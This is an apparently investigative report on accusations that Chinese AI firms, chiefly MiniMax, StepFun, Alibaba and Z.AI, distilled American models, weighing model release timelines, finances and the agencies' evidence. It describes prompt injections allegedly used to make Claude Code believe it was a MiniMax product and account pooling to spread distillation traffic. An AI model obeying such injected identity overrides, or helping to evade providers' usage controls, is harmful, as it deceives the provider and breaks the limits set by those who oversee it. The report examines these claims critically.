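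On 3 July, an insider told Caixin that Alibaba staff would have to uninstall Anthropic's models and agent products by 10 July and use Qoder instead. Caixin's *Alibaba Bans Staff From Using Anthropic AI Tools Over Security Concerns* (2026) says the company had put Claude Code on a list of high-risk software. The stated reason was security, because Anthropic had admitted hiding code in the program to identify certain users. *Alibaba to ban Claude Code in workplace over alleged backdoor risks* (Baptista and Pan, 2026) also cites a source who spoke of embedded backdoors.

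A backdoor normally means a hidden way into a computer. According to Hill, in *Alibaba Reportedly Bans Claude Code Over Security Concerns*, Anthropic described something more limited, an experiment to catch unauthorised resellers and protect its models from distillation. Anthropic said it had already removed the code. Still, a Chinese company had reason to worry about a foreign program that had hidden functions and could read its source code.

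The ban implies that some employees had been using Claude at work, although Anthropic did not allow it. Some of Alibaba's traffic may therefore have come from programmers doing ordinary work. Moving them to Qoder should have been fairly easy, since over 100,000 group employees use it daily, according to Alibaba Cloud's *2026 Gartner® Magic Quadrant™ for Enterprise AI Coding Agents*. The ban took effect three weeks before Anthropic's count ended, but Anthropic gives no monthly figures that would show whether the traffic fell.

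### The Pentagon's list

Alibaba's main dispute with the US government is about alleged links to the Chinese military. The Pentagon keeps a list of "Chinese military companies" under Section 1260H of a 2021 defence law. On 7 October 2025, it told Congress that Alibaba belonged on the list, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Cited Alibaba on China Military Aid in Oct. 7 Memo* (2025). The Pentagon published a version that included Alibaba on 13 February 2026 but withdrew it within minutes without explanation, according to Bloomberg's *US Briefly Names Alibaba, Baidu as Firms Aiding China’s Military* (2026). It formally added the company on 8 June, two days before Anthropic wrote to the senators.

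The list is separate from the Commerce Department's Entity List and does not stop American companies from exporting to Alibaba. It restricts the Pentagon's contracts with the company and, from 2027, its purchases of Alibaba's products through third parties. Alibaba says it makes products for shopping, logistics and business, and denies any military ties. On 23 June it sued in a federal court in California to be removed from the list. Alibaba complained that the label was cutting it off from American capital and partners, according to The Next Web's *Alibaba sues the Pentagon to get off its Chinese military companies list* (2026).

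A related law hurt Alibaba sooner. From 30 June, it barred the Pentagon from doing business with companies whose lobbyists also worked for a firm on the list. *Alibaba gets reprieve on lobbying ban tied to DoD blacklist* (O'Keeffe, 2026) reports that lobbyists had to choose between Alibaba and thousands of defence contractors, and that all of Alibaba's registered lobbyists, more than two dozen, gave up their registrations. Alibaba argued that the law violated its freedom of speech. Judge Eumi Lee suspended the law for Alibaba in July while she considered that argument, and granted a preliminary injunction on 26 October.

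The injunction lets Alibaba hire lobbyists who also represent Pentagon contractors, but it does not take the company off the list. *Alibaba wins injunction against Pentagon contract restrictions tied to China blacklist* (Baptista and Chen, 2026) reports that the main challenge is continuing. In August the Chinese biotechnology company WuXi AppTec won an injunction against its own listing, and an appeals court ordered a lower court to reconsider a similar case brought by the Chinese drone maker DJI. Even if Alibaba wins, the distillation accusations will remain, because its lawsuit concerns only the alleged military ties.

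## MiniMax and its M2 model

MiniMax is a Shanghai company that develops AI models for text, video, speech and music. The NSA, CISA and FBI give its legal name as Shanghai MiniMax Co., Ltd. The parent company, MiniMax Group Inc., is registered in the Cayman Islands, and its shares have traded in Hong Kong since 9 January 2026.

Yan Junjie founded MiniMax at the end of 2021 and is its chairman, chief executive and chief technology officer. He previously spent more than six years at SenseTime, an older Chinese AI company, where he became a vice president. He controls more than half the votes at MiniMax, mostly through shares that carry ten votes each.

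Alibaba is a large shareholder in MiniMax, and an Alibaba investment executive sits on MiniMax's board. MiniMax's *Proposed Revision of Existing Annual Caps for Continuing Connected Transactions* (2026) says that Alibaba paid about $500,000 for access to MiniMax's models in the first half of 2026, and raises the limit on such payments to $33 million a year by 2028. MiniMax also rents computing power from Alibaba's cloud business, so some of MiniMax's traffic may carry Alibaba's network addresses.

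### Products and finances

Before M2, MiniMax earned most of its money from consumer products. Its app Talkie, called Xingye in China, lets people chat with AI characters, and Hailuo AI turns written descriptions into videos. MiniMax reported in its draft prospectus that Talkie and Xingye brought in 35% of revenue in the first nine months of 2025, and Hailuo 33%. Talkie and Xingye earned more from advertising than from user payments. Most of the remaining revenue came from the Open Platform, through which developers and businesses pay to use MiniMax's models.

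That balance has since reversed. According to MiniMax's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026), the Open Platform and other business services accounted for 63% of revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 30% a year earlier. The platform also sells video and speech models, so not all of this revenue came from the M series, but coding and agentic work have become much more important to the company since M2.

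The table combines the interim results with figures from MiniMax's *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

| | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $30.5 million | $79.0 million | $116.6 million |
| Share from outside mainland China | 69.8% | 73.0% | 60.8% |
| Research and development | $189.0 million | $252.8 million | $296.9 million |
| Net loss | $465.2 million | $1,871.6 million | $358.0 million |
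| Adjusted net loss | $244.2 million | $250.9 million | $293.0 million |

The net loss for 2025 makes MiniMax's finances look worse than they were. About $1.6 billion of it came from a rise in the value of preferred shares, which accounting rules treated as a debt until the listing turned them into ordinary shares. The adjusted loss excludes this, along with share-based pay and listing costs. MiniMax still spent about two and a half times its revenue on research in the first half of 2026, mainly because it rented more computing power for training. It can afford this for a while because it had $1.3 billion in cash and similar assets at the end of June and raised about $2 billion more in July by selling shares and convertible bonds.

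### The models from M1 to M3

| Model | Release | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| M1 | June 2025 | reasoning over texts of up to 1 million tokens |
| M2 | 27 October 2025 | coding and agentic tasks |
| M2.1 | December 2025 | longer coding and office tasks |
| M2.5 | February 2026 | coding, tool use and office work |
| M2.7 | by May 2026 | the same, and help with MiniMax's own research |
| M3 | 1 June 2026 in the EU | coding and professional work, with images and video as input |

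MiniMax introduced M2 as "a Mini model built for Max coding & agentic workflows". Agentic work uses many tokens because a model may read files, run programs and correct its mistakes dozens of times before finishing a task. Caixin Global's *MiniMax Unveils M2 Model to Compete on Speed and Cost* (2025) explains that MiniMax wanted to serve developers who found foreign models too slow and expensive, and cheaper Chinese ones not good enough.

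MiniMax kept the cost of M2 down by making it small. M2 is a mixture-of-experts model with 230 billion parameters, but it uses only about 10 billion for each token, compared with 32 billion for Moonshot's K2. It reportedly ran twice as fast as Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 8% of the price (TechNode, 2025). MiniMax promoted M2 for use inside Anthropic's Claude Code, which developers can set to send requests to another company's model, so M2 was a direct substitute for Claude.

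Willison (2025) notes in *MiniMax M2 & Agent* that M2 performed about as well as Claude Sonnet 4 in MiniMax's own tests. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked M2 the best open-weight model then available. MiniMax says M2 became the first Chinese model to process more than 50 billion tokens a day on the routing service OpenRouter.

MiniMax has published the weights of M1, M2 and M3, but its licences have become stricter. The reference site systems-analysis.ru reports that M1 has a permissive Apache licence, while M2.7 requires permission for commercial use. M3 allows commercial use with attribution and notice, but permission is required first for a product that earns more than $20 million a year. M3 was the newest language model in the company's August results, which also mention a new open-weight video model, H3.

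### How MiniMax says it trained M2

MiniMax pretrained M2 on 29.2 trillion tokens of web pages, books, academic papers, code and other text, according to its technical report, *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026). By the same rule of thumb as for DeepSeek's V3, that would take about 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly half as many as for V3.

For coding, MiniMax collected pull requests (changes that programmers propose to shared software projects) from the code-hosting site GitHub, along with the tests that check whether each change works. An agent then built a working copy of the software for each pull request. In a bug-fixing task, the model had to make the failing tests pass without breaking any that already passed. The test results supplied the score for reinforcement learning, so this method needs no stronger model to judge the work.

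For web research, office documents, financial analysis and slides, MiniMax instead "distilled" examples from "a rotating set of strong teacher models". The teachers produced complete records of how they carried out each task, and MiniMax kept the records that passed its checks. For slides, it preferred teachers whose work had the visual quality it wanted M2 to learn.

MiniMax acknowledges using distillation in the M2 series but does not identify the teacher models in its description of the method. They could have been MiniMax's own models, open-weight models from other developers, or restricted models such as Claude and Gemini. Only the use of restricted models would support the agencies' charge. The distillation MiniMax acknowledges also concerns mostly office work and research, whereas the agencies and Anthropic emphasise software engineering.

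### What the agencies allege

According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, MiniMax distilled chain-of-thought reasoning, reinforcement learning, supervised fine-tuning and software engineering capabilities in late 2025 "to improve its M2 model". The agencies name three sources from Anthropic (Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Code) and three from Google (Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and "Gemini 1"). MiniMax is the only one of the six companies for which they list no OpenAI model.

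Some of these names are imprecise. Claude Code is a program that sends requests to Claude models, so the agencies must mean records of its coding sessions. "Claude Opus" could be any of three models on sale in late 2025. "Gemini 1" is harder to explain, because Google had retired its Gemini 1.0 and 1.5 models by the end of September 2025. MiniMax could have used answers it had saved earlier, or the agencies may have copied a shortened label, but answers from a model that old would have been of little use for training M2 in software engineering.

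Gemini 3 Pro came out too late for the original M2 to have learned from the public version. Google released it on 18 November 2025, 22 days after MiniMax released M2. The later M2 models explain the mismatch. MiniMax released M2.1 about five weeks after Gemini 3 Pro came out, which was enough time to collect its answers and use them in post-training, and released M2.5 nearly three months after Gemini 3 Pro. The agencies also wrote that MiniMax used the data to "improve" M2, which fits updates to an existing model. The dating error in their charge against DeepSeek is more serious.

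If this reading is right, the charge has little bearing on how good M2 was at launch. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had been available for months by then and could have contributed to the first version, but the agencies do not say which data went into which version.

### The two claims about Claude Code

Separately from the distillation charge, the agencies write that MiniMax used Claude Code "for internal software development tasks", including writing, analysing and improving code, and that the company tried to trick the program "into believing it was a MiniMax product".

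The first claim describes the ordinary use of a tool. If a MiniMax engineer asks Claude Code to repair a program that loads training data, M2 may be finished sooner, but the repair doesn't train M2 to imitate Claude. For distillation, MiniMax would also have to save the session and train M2 to predict what Claude had written. Using the tool would still break Anthropic's ban on Chinese companies.

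The same session can serve both purposes because its record is easy to keep. Anthropic can see the session in its logs but not what MiniMax does with it afterwards. The claim about internal use is therefore credible and fairly minor on its own, and such use could also be an innocent explanation for part of the traffic Anthropic counted.

The claim about trickery is harder to interpret. The agencies say MiniMax used prompt injections, text inserted into a model's input to override its instructions. Claude Code's instructions normally describe the model as Anthropic's coding assistant, so the inserted text presumably described it as made by MiniMax.

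MiniMax could have wanted this to get cleaner training data. A model trained on sessions in which the assistant calls itself Claude may later call itself Claude too, and changing the name in advance would avoid having to edit it out. The change would also help MiniMax present Claude's answers to customers as its own, as DeepSeek and Moonshot allegedly did, though the agencies do not accuse MiniMax of that.

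The altered text may also have a more innocent explanation. MiniMax advertised M2 for use inside Claude Code, so its engineers had good reason to test the two together and to replace the instructions that identified the model as Anthropic's. In such a test, the altered text would go to M2, and Claude would not be involved. The agencies make the claim in one sentence and give no example of the text, which is too little to decide between these explanations.

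### Anthropic's account of the campaign

Anthropic counted over 13 million exchanges in the MiniMax case, the largest of the three it made public in February 2026 and nearly four-fifths of their combined total. The requests concerned agentic coding and tool use, including the coordination of several tools in one task. Anthropic checked the timing of the requests against MiniMax's public product plans to confirm that they came from the company.

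Anthropic detected the campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. Anthropic says this let it follow the whole process, "from data generation through to model launch". When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Anthropic doesn't name MiniMax's model or its own. Three MiniMax models are obvious candidates, and each came out soon after a different Claude release.

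| MiniMax model | Claude models released in the two months before it |
|---|---|
| M2, October 2025 | Sonnet 4.5 on 29 September, Haiku 4.5 on 15 October |
| M2.1, December 2025 | Opus 4.5 on 24 November |
| M2.5, February 2026 | Opus 4.6 on 5 February |

The agencies' list of models fits M2.1 best. It includes Claude Opus and Gemini 3 Pro but not Sonnet 4.5, which would have been the natural choice for collecting coding examples in October. M2.5 is less likely to be the model in Anthropic's account because it came out so soon after Opus 4.6 that MiniMax would have had little time to use Opus 4.6's answers. But the agencies and Anthropic may be describing different parts of a longer campaign.

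The timing supports Anthropic's view of the purpose, but less strongly than it first appears. Distillation would be expected to produce heavy traffic before a release, because the company needs examples to train the model. However, MiniMax released three M2 models in less than four months, so almost any traffic between late August 2025 and mid-February 2026 would have come within two months of a launch. The match with the release schedule could easily be a coincidence. The traffic could also have come from testing, since developers test their rivals' models most heavily just before a launch.

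The quick switch to a new Claude model has a similar weakness. A distiller wants the strongest available teacher and has no reason to wait, but ordinary programmers also try new models on the first day, and switching often only requires changing a name in a settings file. Moving so much traffic at once does suggest central control, because hundreds of unrelated customers behind a reseller would probably have switched more gradually.

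The volume is better evidence. MiniMax had 415 full-time employees at the end of 2025, so 13 million exchanges comes to about 31,000 per employee. If the campaign lasted three months, which is a guess because Anthropic gives no dates, that is nearly 500 requests per employee each working day. A programmer using a coding agent can make that many, because each step the agent takes is a separate request, but the whole staff, including lawyers and salespeople, could hardly have done so. Internal software development may account for some of the traffic, but probably not most of it.

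Anthropic could strengthen its case without revealing how it detects such campaigns. It has the logs of Claude's answers, and anyone can download M2's weights. If MiniMax trained M2 on those answers, M2 should assign them an unusually high probability compared with similar answers that MiniMax never received. Such a test can miss data that made up only a small part of the training, but a clear positive result would connect the traffic to the finished model. Anthropic's February account does not include such a result. In September, Anthropic named MiniMax again without giving a new count.

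### What MiniMax has said

MiniMax has said very little about the accusations. It did not respond to The Next Web's request for comment on the advisory, and Lv and Zhang's *Chinese AI Startups MiniMax, DeepSeek, Moonshot Face Distillation Accusations*, published in Yicai the day after Anthropic released its account, includes no reply from the company.

MiniMax's most relevant statement is a document on M3 that it prepared under the European Union's AI Act, which requires developers to summarise their training data and say which AI models generated any of it. *M3-the Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) says that MiniMax generated synthetic data with its own models, including M2.7, and names no American model.

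This answers the question clearly, but only for M3. If earlier M2 models learned from Claude, M2.7 could have passed some of that on to M3 without MiniMax sending Claude another request. The summary also says that "MiniMax and our suppliers" produce customised synthetic data, but not which models the suppliers use. This omission is important because Anthropic has accused other Chinese developers of obtaining Claude's answers through intermediaries.

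Investors have learned even less from the company's filings. In the draft prospectus, written before Anthropic's accusation, MiniMax warned that its training data might include other people's work "without all required third-party consent". It detailed one case, a September 2025 lawsuit in which Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery alleged that Hailuo produced images and videos of their characters. MiniMax estimated its worst-case loss at $75 million, based on about 500 works and the maximum award of $150,000 for each. The lawsuit is about film copyright and does not involve Claude.

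MiniMax's annual report came out in April 2026, two months after the accusation. Its list of principal risks repeats the general warning about intellectual property but does not mention Anthropic or distillation. The interim results of 26 August do not mention the accusation either. In them, MiniMax says only that some subsidiaries face several intellectual property disputes, and that it has set aside no money for these because it cannot predict the outcome. Anthropic had not announced a lawsuit, so there may have been no claim to report, and the advisory came out 13 days after the results.

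The omission matters because MiniMax earns most of its revenue outside mainland China. American sanctions that discouraged foreign customers or payment companies from dealing with it would threaten that income, even if no court ruled on distillation. Investors did not seem worried at first. According to Lv and Zhang, the shares rose 5.5% to HK$886.50 on the morning after the accusation, after falling more than 13% the day before. In July MiniMax sold new shares at HK$268, less than a third of that price. The lower price is not evidence that investors had changed their minds about the accusation, because companies usually sell new shares at a discount and many things can move the price of a young, loss-making company.

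## StepFun and its Step 4 model

StepFun is a Shanghai company that develops AI models for phones, cars and software agents. The NSA, CISA and FBI give its legal name as Shanghai Jieyue Xingchen Intelligence Technology Co., Ltd. Jieyue (阶跃) means a step, as in a mathematical step function, and Xingchen (星辰) means stars. Of the six companies, StepFun is the least known outside China. The charge against it is unusual because it concerns Step 4, a model that StepFun does not appear to have released.

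Jiang Daxin, a former global vice-president of Microsoft, founded StepFun in 2023, according to 凤凰网科技's *阶跃星辰被曝最快今日提交港股IPO申请，估值最高120亿美元* (2026). He and many of his colleagues previously worked at Microsoft Research Asia, Microsoft's Beijing laboratory, according to China AI Map's *StepFun (阶跃星辰)*, a profile on an anonymous reference site. Yin Qi, who co-founded the facial recognition company Megvii, became StepFun's chairman in January 2026.

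### Investors and the suspended listing

StepFun raised more than 20 billion yuan (about $3 billion) in two rounds in the first half of 2026. The second round raised nearly $2.5 billion, and several of its investors make phones or phone parts. They include the phone maker ZTE, the contract manufacturers Huaqin and Longcheer, and the image sensor company OmniVision. Tencent invested for the third time, according to 鉅亨網's *階躍星辰*, a page of news summaries. Hong Kong's state-owned investment company also took part, making its first direct investment in a developer of general-purpose models.

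Shanghai's state investors invested in StepFun earlier. Wikipedia cites a December 2024 South China Morning Post report that a Shanghai firm had helped the company raise "hundreds of millions of dollars". The city's stake gives officials a plausible way to learn about StepFun's business, which is relevant to the agencies' claim that the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. But the stake does not show that anyone in government knew where the company got its training data.

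In April 2026 StepFun became a joint-stock company and gave up its offshore holding structure so that it could list directly in Hong Kong. By June its main investors were proposing a valuation of up to $12 billion, roughly 70 times the company's expected 2026 revenue of about 1.2 billion yuan. Its 2025 revenue was about 500 million yuan ($70 million).

StepFun has since suspended the listing, according to a Reuters report of 4 December that 鉅亨網 summarises. The suspension followed the fall of Chen Jining, Shanghai's Communist Party secretary, in an anti-corruption investigation, as regulators widened their review of technology investments he had supported. Lianhe Zaobao's *陈吉宁落马后 阶跃星辰和无问芯穹据报暂停赴港上市* (2026) also links the suspension to Chen's fall, not to distillation. The suspension delays a public prospectus, in which StepFun would have to describe its main legal risks.

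### Models for phones and cars

StepFun has few chatbot users. Its app was not among China's ten most used AI apps in March 2026, and it had stopped promoting an earlier role-playing app. Its main strategy is to supply models to device makers. DoNews' *阶跃星辰冲刺港股，起底第三股的底牌与悬念* (2026) names OPPO, Honor and ZTE as partners. StepFun says its models are on more than 42 million devices and are used nearly 20 million times a day. The commercial reason for this strategy, according to DoNews, is that a manufacturer that has built a model into a phone or a car dashboard cannot switch to a cheaper one as easily as a developer who buys a model through an API.

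StepFun's best-known partner in the car industry is Geely. The two companies jointly released two open-weight models, one for video and one for speech, in February 2025.

StepFun announced Step Edge, four models that run directly on phones and other devices, in July 2026. According to IT之家's *阶跃星辰发布Step Edge端侧模型全家桶，瞄准手机等终端AI应用* (2026), they can carry out a simple command in as little as 0.1 seconds without an internet connection, while harder tasks go to larger models in the cloud. A day later StepFun presented its phone, the STEPX Neo, with an operating system called Step AOS and a personal agent called Amoo. Caixin's *StepFun Aims to Bring AI to the Masses With Smartphone* (2026) reports that the company wanted more control over how consumers use AI services. The phone also makes StepFun a competitor of its partners, including ZTE, which is also an investor.

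### The models from Step-2 to Step 5

| Model | Release | Parameters | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-2 | July 2024 | 1 trillion | closed |
| Step 3 | July 2025 | 321 billion | open, Apache 2.0 licence |
| Step 3.5 Flash | February 2026 | 196 billion, 11 billion per token | open |
| Step 3.7 Flash | 28 May 2026 | 198 billion, 11 billion per token | open, Apache 2.0 licence |
| Step 5 Preview | 20 September 2026, weights on 15 October | 600 billion, 27 billion per token | open |
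| Step 5 | 1 December 2026 | 600 billion, 27 billion per token | not yet published on 2 December |

When StepFun released Step 3, it also formed an alliance with Huawei, Biren, Moore Threads and other Chinese chipmakers to make models and domestic chips work better together. It still trained Step 3.5 Flash on Nvidia hardware. The StepFun Team's *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the model's technical report, describes a cluster of 4,096 H800 chips, twice as many as DeepSeek used for V3. But with 11 billion active parameters and 17.2 trillion tokens, pretraining would have taken only about 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations by the usual rule of thumb, a third of the figure for V3.

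StepFun designed Step 3.5 Flash for agents and prioritized quick responses. The model scored 51.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 in the company's own tests, and StepFun said its overall performance was on par with GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Step 3.7 Flash added the ability to read images. NVIDIA's *stepfun-ai / step-3-7-flash* (2026) lists the same Terminal-Bench score for the newer model. That score was probably copied from Step 3.5 Flash, so it doesn't show whether the model's coding improved.

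Step 5 is about three times as large as the Flash models. Artificial Analysis' *Step 5 Preview* gave the preview 44 points on the firm's general index in September, and StepFun said this put it among the top three open-weight models. The finished Step 5 scored 40 in December, according to ifanr's *国产大模型再迎新进展！阶跃 Step 5 发布，智能与效率同步提升* (2026). The two scores are on different scales, so the lower one does not show a decline. *StepFun Ships Step 5, a 600B-Parameter Model That Cuts AI Task Costs* (Faisal, 2026) compares the 40 with a score of 29 for the preview. It also cites StepFun's estimate that the finished model costs about 36% less per task.

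### The missing Step 4

StepFun keeps a separate Hugging Face collection for each of its open models. Its *Step-5-Preview* page lists collections for Step 3, Step 3.5 Flash, Step 3.7 Flash and Step 5 Preview, but none for Step 4. A closed model would not appear there, but DoNews reported on 10 June 2026 that StepFun had so far released only the Step 1 to Step 3 series, and the company's next flagship was Step 5 Preview. StepFun could have released a closed Step 4 between June and September, but there is no sign of one, and there are no public test scores for it.

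Superstition may explain the gap. The Chinese word for "four" sounds like the word for "death", so some manufacturers skip the number. The phone brand OnePlus, for example, went from the OnePlus 3 series to the OnePlus 5. StepFun may have developed a model as Step 4 and released it as Step 5, though this is a guess.

The agencies published their advisory twelve days before StepFun announced Step 5 Preview. They don't explain where they got the name "Step 4". If it came from StepFun's internal messages or files, they had inside information about the company's plans, and their evidence may be better than it looks. If they assumed that Step 4 would follow Step 3, they did not know which model the data was for. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) repeats the name without noting that no such model was on the market.

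### What the agencies allege

The agencies write that StepFun distilled data from nine American models "between late 2025 and early 2026" to improve Step 4's coding and agentic functions. Four of the models are from Anthropic and five from OpenAI.

| Model in the advisory | Public release |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 7 August 2025 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 August 2025, through the API from 6 October |
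| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 October 2025 |
| GPT-5.1 | 12 November 2025 |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 13 November 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 |

All nine models fit the stated period. The list has no impossible dates, unlike the charge against DeepSeek, and no duplicates or retired models, unlike the charge against Moonshot. It also ends at a plausible point, before Claude Opus 4.6, which came out on 5 February 2026. A company looking for coding examples would have wanted that model, so either StepFun had stopped by then or the agencies' evidence does not go further.

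According to SecureWorld, the agencies also single out StepFun for spreading its use of American models across pools of employee accounts. Pooling accounts is compatible with distillation, but it could also be a way to give programmers cheap access to coding tools. Ordinary programming could also explain much of the list of models, since GPT-5.1 Codex is a coding model and Claude Code can use the small Haiku model for minor jobs. As in MiniMax's case, such use would break Anthropic's rules without being distillation in itself.

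The agencies give no number of exchanges, tokens or accounts for StepFun, so their description of the campaigns as "industrial-scale" rests, in its case, on a total for all six companies. RANE's *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Companies of Distillation* (2026) ranks the accusations against StepFun below those against DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

### Which model could have used the data

If "Step 4" is a mistake for a released model, that model is most likely Step 3.5 Flash, which fits the dates best. It came out in February 2026, about two months after GPT-5.2, and StepFun designed it for the two skills the agencies mention.

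Its training data also makes this plausible. StepFun first fine-tuned the model on about 871,000 examples containing 7.2 billion tokens. About 3.4 billion of those tokens came from examples of coding, tool use and web research, which made up 56% of the training mixture after StepFun weighted the categories. A campaign that collected even one or two billion tokens could have supplied much of this material.

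StepFun gives a different account of where the examples came from. For coding, it used much the same test-based method as MiniMax, with 50,000 environments built from more than 15,000 public software projects. For tool use, a program combined simple actions into longer tasks, ran the attempts and kept those that succeeded, producing over 100,000 examples. StepFun also openly distilled its own models, training separate expert versions by reinforcement learning and using their answers to train the final version.

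These methods reduce the need for an outside teacher but do not rule one out, because tests can show that a solution works whichever model wrote it. StepFun writes that its material included open-source data, users' sessions and synthetic text, but its description of the process does not identify every model that wrote that text. The only outside model it names there is DeepSeek's R1, which it used to remove research questions that were too easy. Public datasets, like the web pages DeepSeek used, can also contain answers from American models.

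Step 5 is the other candidate, especially if StepFun once called it Step 4, but the interval is much longer. By the time the preview came out, GPT-5.2 was nine months old and stronger models had replaced it. StepFun could have used the answers early in development, but by September 2026 they would have been a poor choice for a final round of training.

### Evidence from outside the advisory

The advisory appears to be the only public source accusing StepFun. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have publicly accused the company, and no independent researcher seems to have published evidence against it. According to Just Security's summary, the American labs' February disclosures concern other companies, as does Anthropic's June letter, according to Lawfare.

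Anthropic's September report covered campaigns detected since February 2026, and StepFun's had probably ended by then, which would explain why the report doesn't mention it. It is harder to explain why Anthropic didn't mention StepFun in February, when the alleged campaign was under way or had just finished and Anthropic named DeepSeek over only 150,000 exchanges. StepFun's use of Claude may have been smaller than that, or Anthropic may have failed to recognise the employee accounts as one operation. The agencies could also have relied mainly on information from OpenAI, which made five of the nine models.

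StepFun's own publications show that somebody ran Claude for the company's benefit, but they don't show that StepFun trained on Claude's answers. *阶跃发布旗舰模型 Step 5 Preview* (2026) compares StepFun's model with Claude Opus 5 on two long experiments. In one of them, Step 5 Preview had 24 hours to improve a small Qwen model's score on a mathematics exam. It could send requests to an "API annotator", apparently another model that labels or writes training examples, and decide how to use the replies. The Qwen model's score rose from 53.3% to 60%, matching Claude Opus 5's result. The exam has 30 problems, so the gain is about two more correct answers.

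The experiment is close to automated distillation, with an open-weight model as the student. StepFun does not name the annotator, which could be one of its own models. The comparison also required access to Claude Opus 5. This raises the same question as Moonshot's tests of Fable 5, although an outside tester could have run that part.

StepFun does not appear to have replied publicly to the advisory. It could answer part of the charge by explaining what Step 4 was. Anthropic and OpenAI could test the charge without StepFun's help by comparing their logs with the published weights of Step 3.5 Flash, as Anthropic could do with MiniMax's M2.

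## Z.AI, formerly Zhipu AI, and its GLM models

Z.AI is a Beijing company that develops the GLM models and sells access to them through an API and a coding subscription. It adopted Z.ai as its international brand in July 2025 but still uses its original name, Zhipu (智谱), in China. Its shares trade in Hong Kong under a third name, Knowledge Atlas Technology Joint Stock. The NSA, CISA and FBI call it only "Z.AI", although they give full registered names for DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and StepFun. Anthropic and the US Commerce Department call it Zhipu.

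### From Tsinghua University to the stock exchange

Zhipu grew out of the Knowledge Engineering Group, a computer science laboratory at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The laboratory had built AMiner, a search engine for researchers and their papers, and its members founded the company in 2019. Tang Jie and Li Juanzi, both Tsinghua professors, led the research, and Zhang Peng became chief executive. GLM stands for General Language Model, a design that Tang and his colleagues published in 2021. His co-authors included Yang Zhilin, a former student who later founded Moonshot.

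The company's investors include Alibaba, Tencent and Prosperity7, a fund owned by the Saudi oil company Aramco. Funds owned by the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu also invested in 2025. Many of its customers are close to the state too. Zhipu earned about 85% of its revenue in the first half of 2025 by installing models on customers' own servers, which suits government bodies and state-owned companies that want to keep their data in-house. OpenAI, a competitor, wrote in June 2025 that Zhipu had received more than $1.4 billion from state-backed investors and was seeking government contracts abroad. Officials therefore have many reasons to follow the company's work, but they may not know where its training data comes from.

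Zhipu listed on the main board of the Hong Kong exchange on 8 January 2026, a day before MiniMax. DoNews' *智谱澄清未撤回A股IPO辅导备案* (2026) describes it as the first listed company in the world whose main business is large AI models. Zhipu raised about HK$4.3 billion ($560 million). It now plans to sell shares on a mainland exchange as well, and shareholders approved the plan on 22 June.

### The Entity List

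The Commerce Department added Zhipu and several of its subsidiaries to the Entity List in January 2025, saying they were helping to modernise China's military by developing and integrating advanced AI research. Zhipu replied that the decision had no factual basis and would not seriously affect its business. The dispute did not concern distillation, which became a public issue only later that month, when DeepSeek released R1.

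Officials normally refuse licences for exports to companies on the Entity List, so Zhipu could no longer openly buy even the weaker Nvidia chips made for the Chinese market. It could still use the chips it already had or rent others abroad. The listing gave it a stronger reason than its rivals had to get its models working on Chinese chips. It also left the US government with less to threaten the company with, since Z.AI had already been on the list for eighteen months when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of it after the release of Moonshot's K3.

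Lv and Zhang report that in February 2026 Z.AI publicly asked for help with a shortage of computing power.

### GLM-5.2 and the coding subscription

| Model | Release in 2026 | Notable for |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | February | 744 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active per token |
| GLM-5.2 | 13 June | coding, with up to 1 million tokens of text at once |
| GLM-5.3 | by mid-August | cybersecurity |
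| GLM-5.3-Flash | 26 August | low price, image input and use of Chinese chips |
| GLM-5.4 | by late November | a stopgap before GLM-5.5 |
| GLM-5.5 | planned for November, now late | about 3 trillion parameters |

GLM-5.2 made the company widely known in the United States. *China’s Zhipu AI sparks new ‘DeepSeek moment’ with cost-effective coding model* (Shen, 2026) reports that it was the first Chinese model to reach the top three worldwide on a major benchmark. Matt Velloso, a former vice-president at Meta and Google DeepMind, called the model the "first open model that passes the bar as a daily driver".

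By early July, GLM-5.2 ranked second on Code Arena for front-end programming, which covers websites and the visible parts of apps, but fifth on Artificial Analysis' general index. A Reuters report in AsiaOne, *A new, inexpensive Chinese AI model is catching up with Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026), gives these rankings and puts the model's operating cost at about a sixth of that of closed American models. David Sacks, the former White House adviser who had accused DeepSeek of distillation, judged GLM-5.2 "just a tick below" Claude Opus 4.8 and level with GPT-5.5. The agencies later named both models as Z.AI's sources.

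The launch was also well timed, coming the day after Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5 on government orders. Anthropic kept the model off until 1 July. Z.AI alluded to the shutdown in its announcement, mentioning frontier models that "suddenly become unavailable", according to GMT8 Press' *After the ban of the strongest Anthropic model* (2026). Some experts Reuters interviewed thought the suspension had increased demand for GLM-5.2, so its popularity in June is not purely a measure of its quality.

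Z.AI first offered GLM-5.2 to subscribers of its GLM Coding Plan, with the API and open weights to follow. The plan has Lite, Pro, Max and Team versions and competes directly with Anthropic's subscriptions for Claude Code. Like MiniMax's M2, the GLM models work inside Claude Code, which looks and works much as before, but a GLM model writes the code and the user pays Z.AI. When Z.AI introduced the plan in September 2025, prices started at $3 a month, compared with $20 for Claude's cheapest monthly subscription.

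This business gives Z.AI a clear motive to study how Claude behaves inside Claude Code, because a model that handles the program's tools and instructions as Claude does is easier to substitute for Claude. Z.AI can learn some of this legitimately from its own subscribers' sessions, which reach its servers with the instructions that Claude Code adds. However, those sessions contain GLM's answers rather than Claude's.

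### GLM-5.3 and its cybersecurity claims

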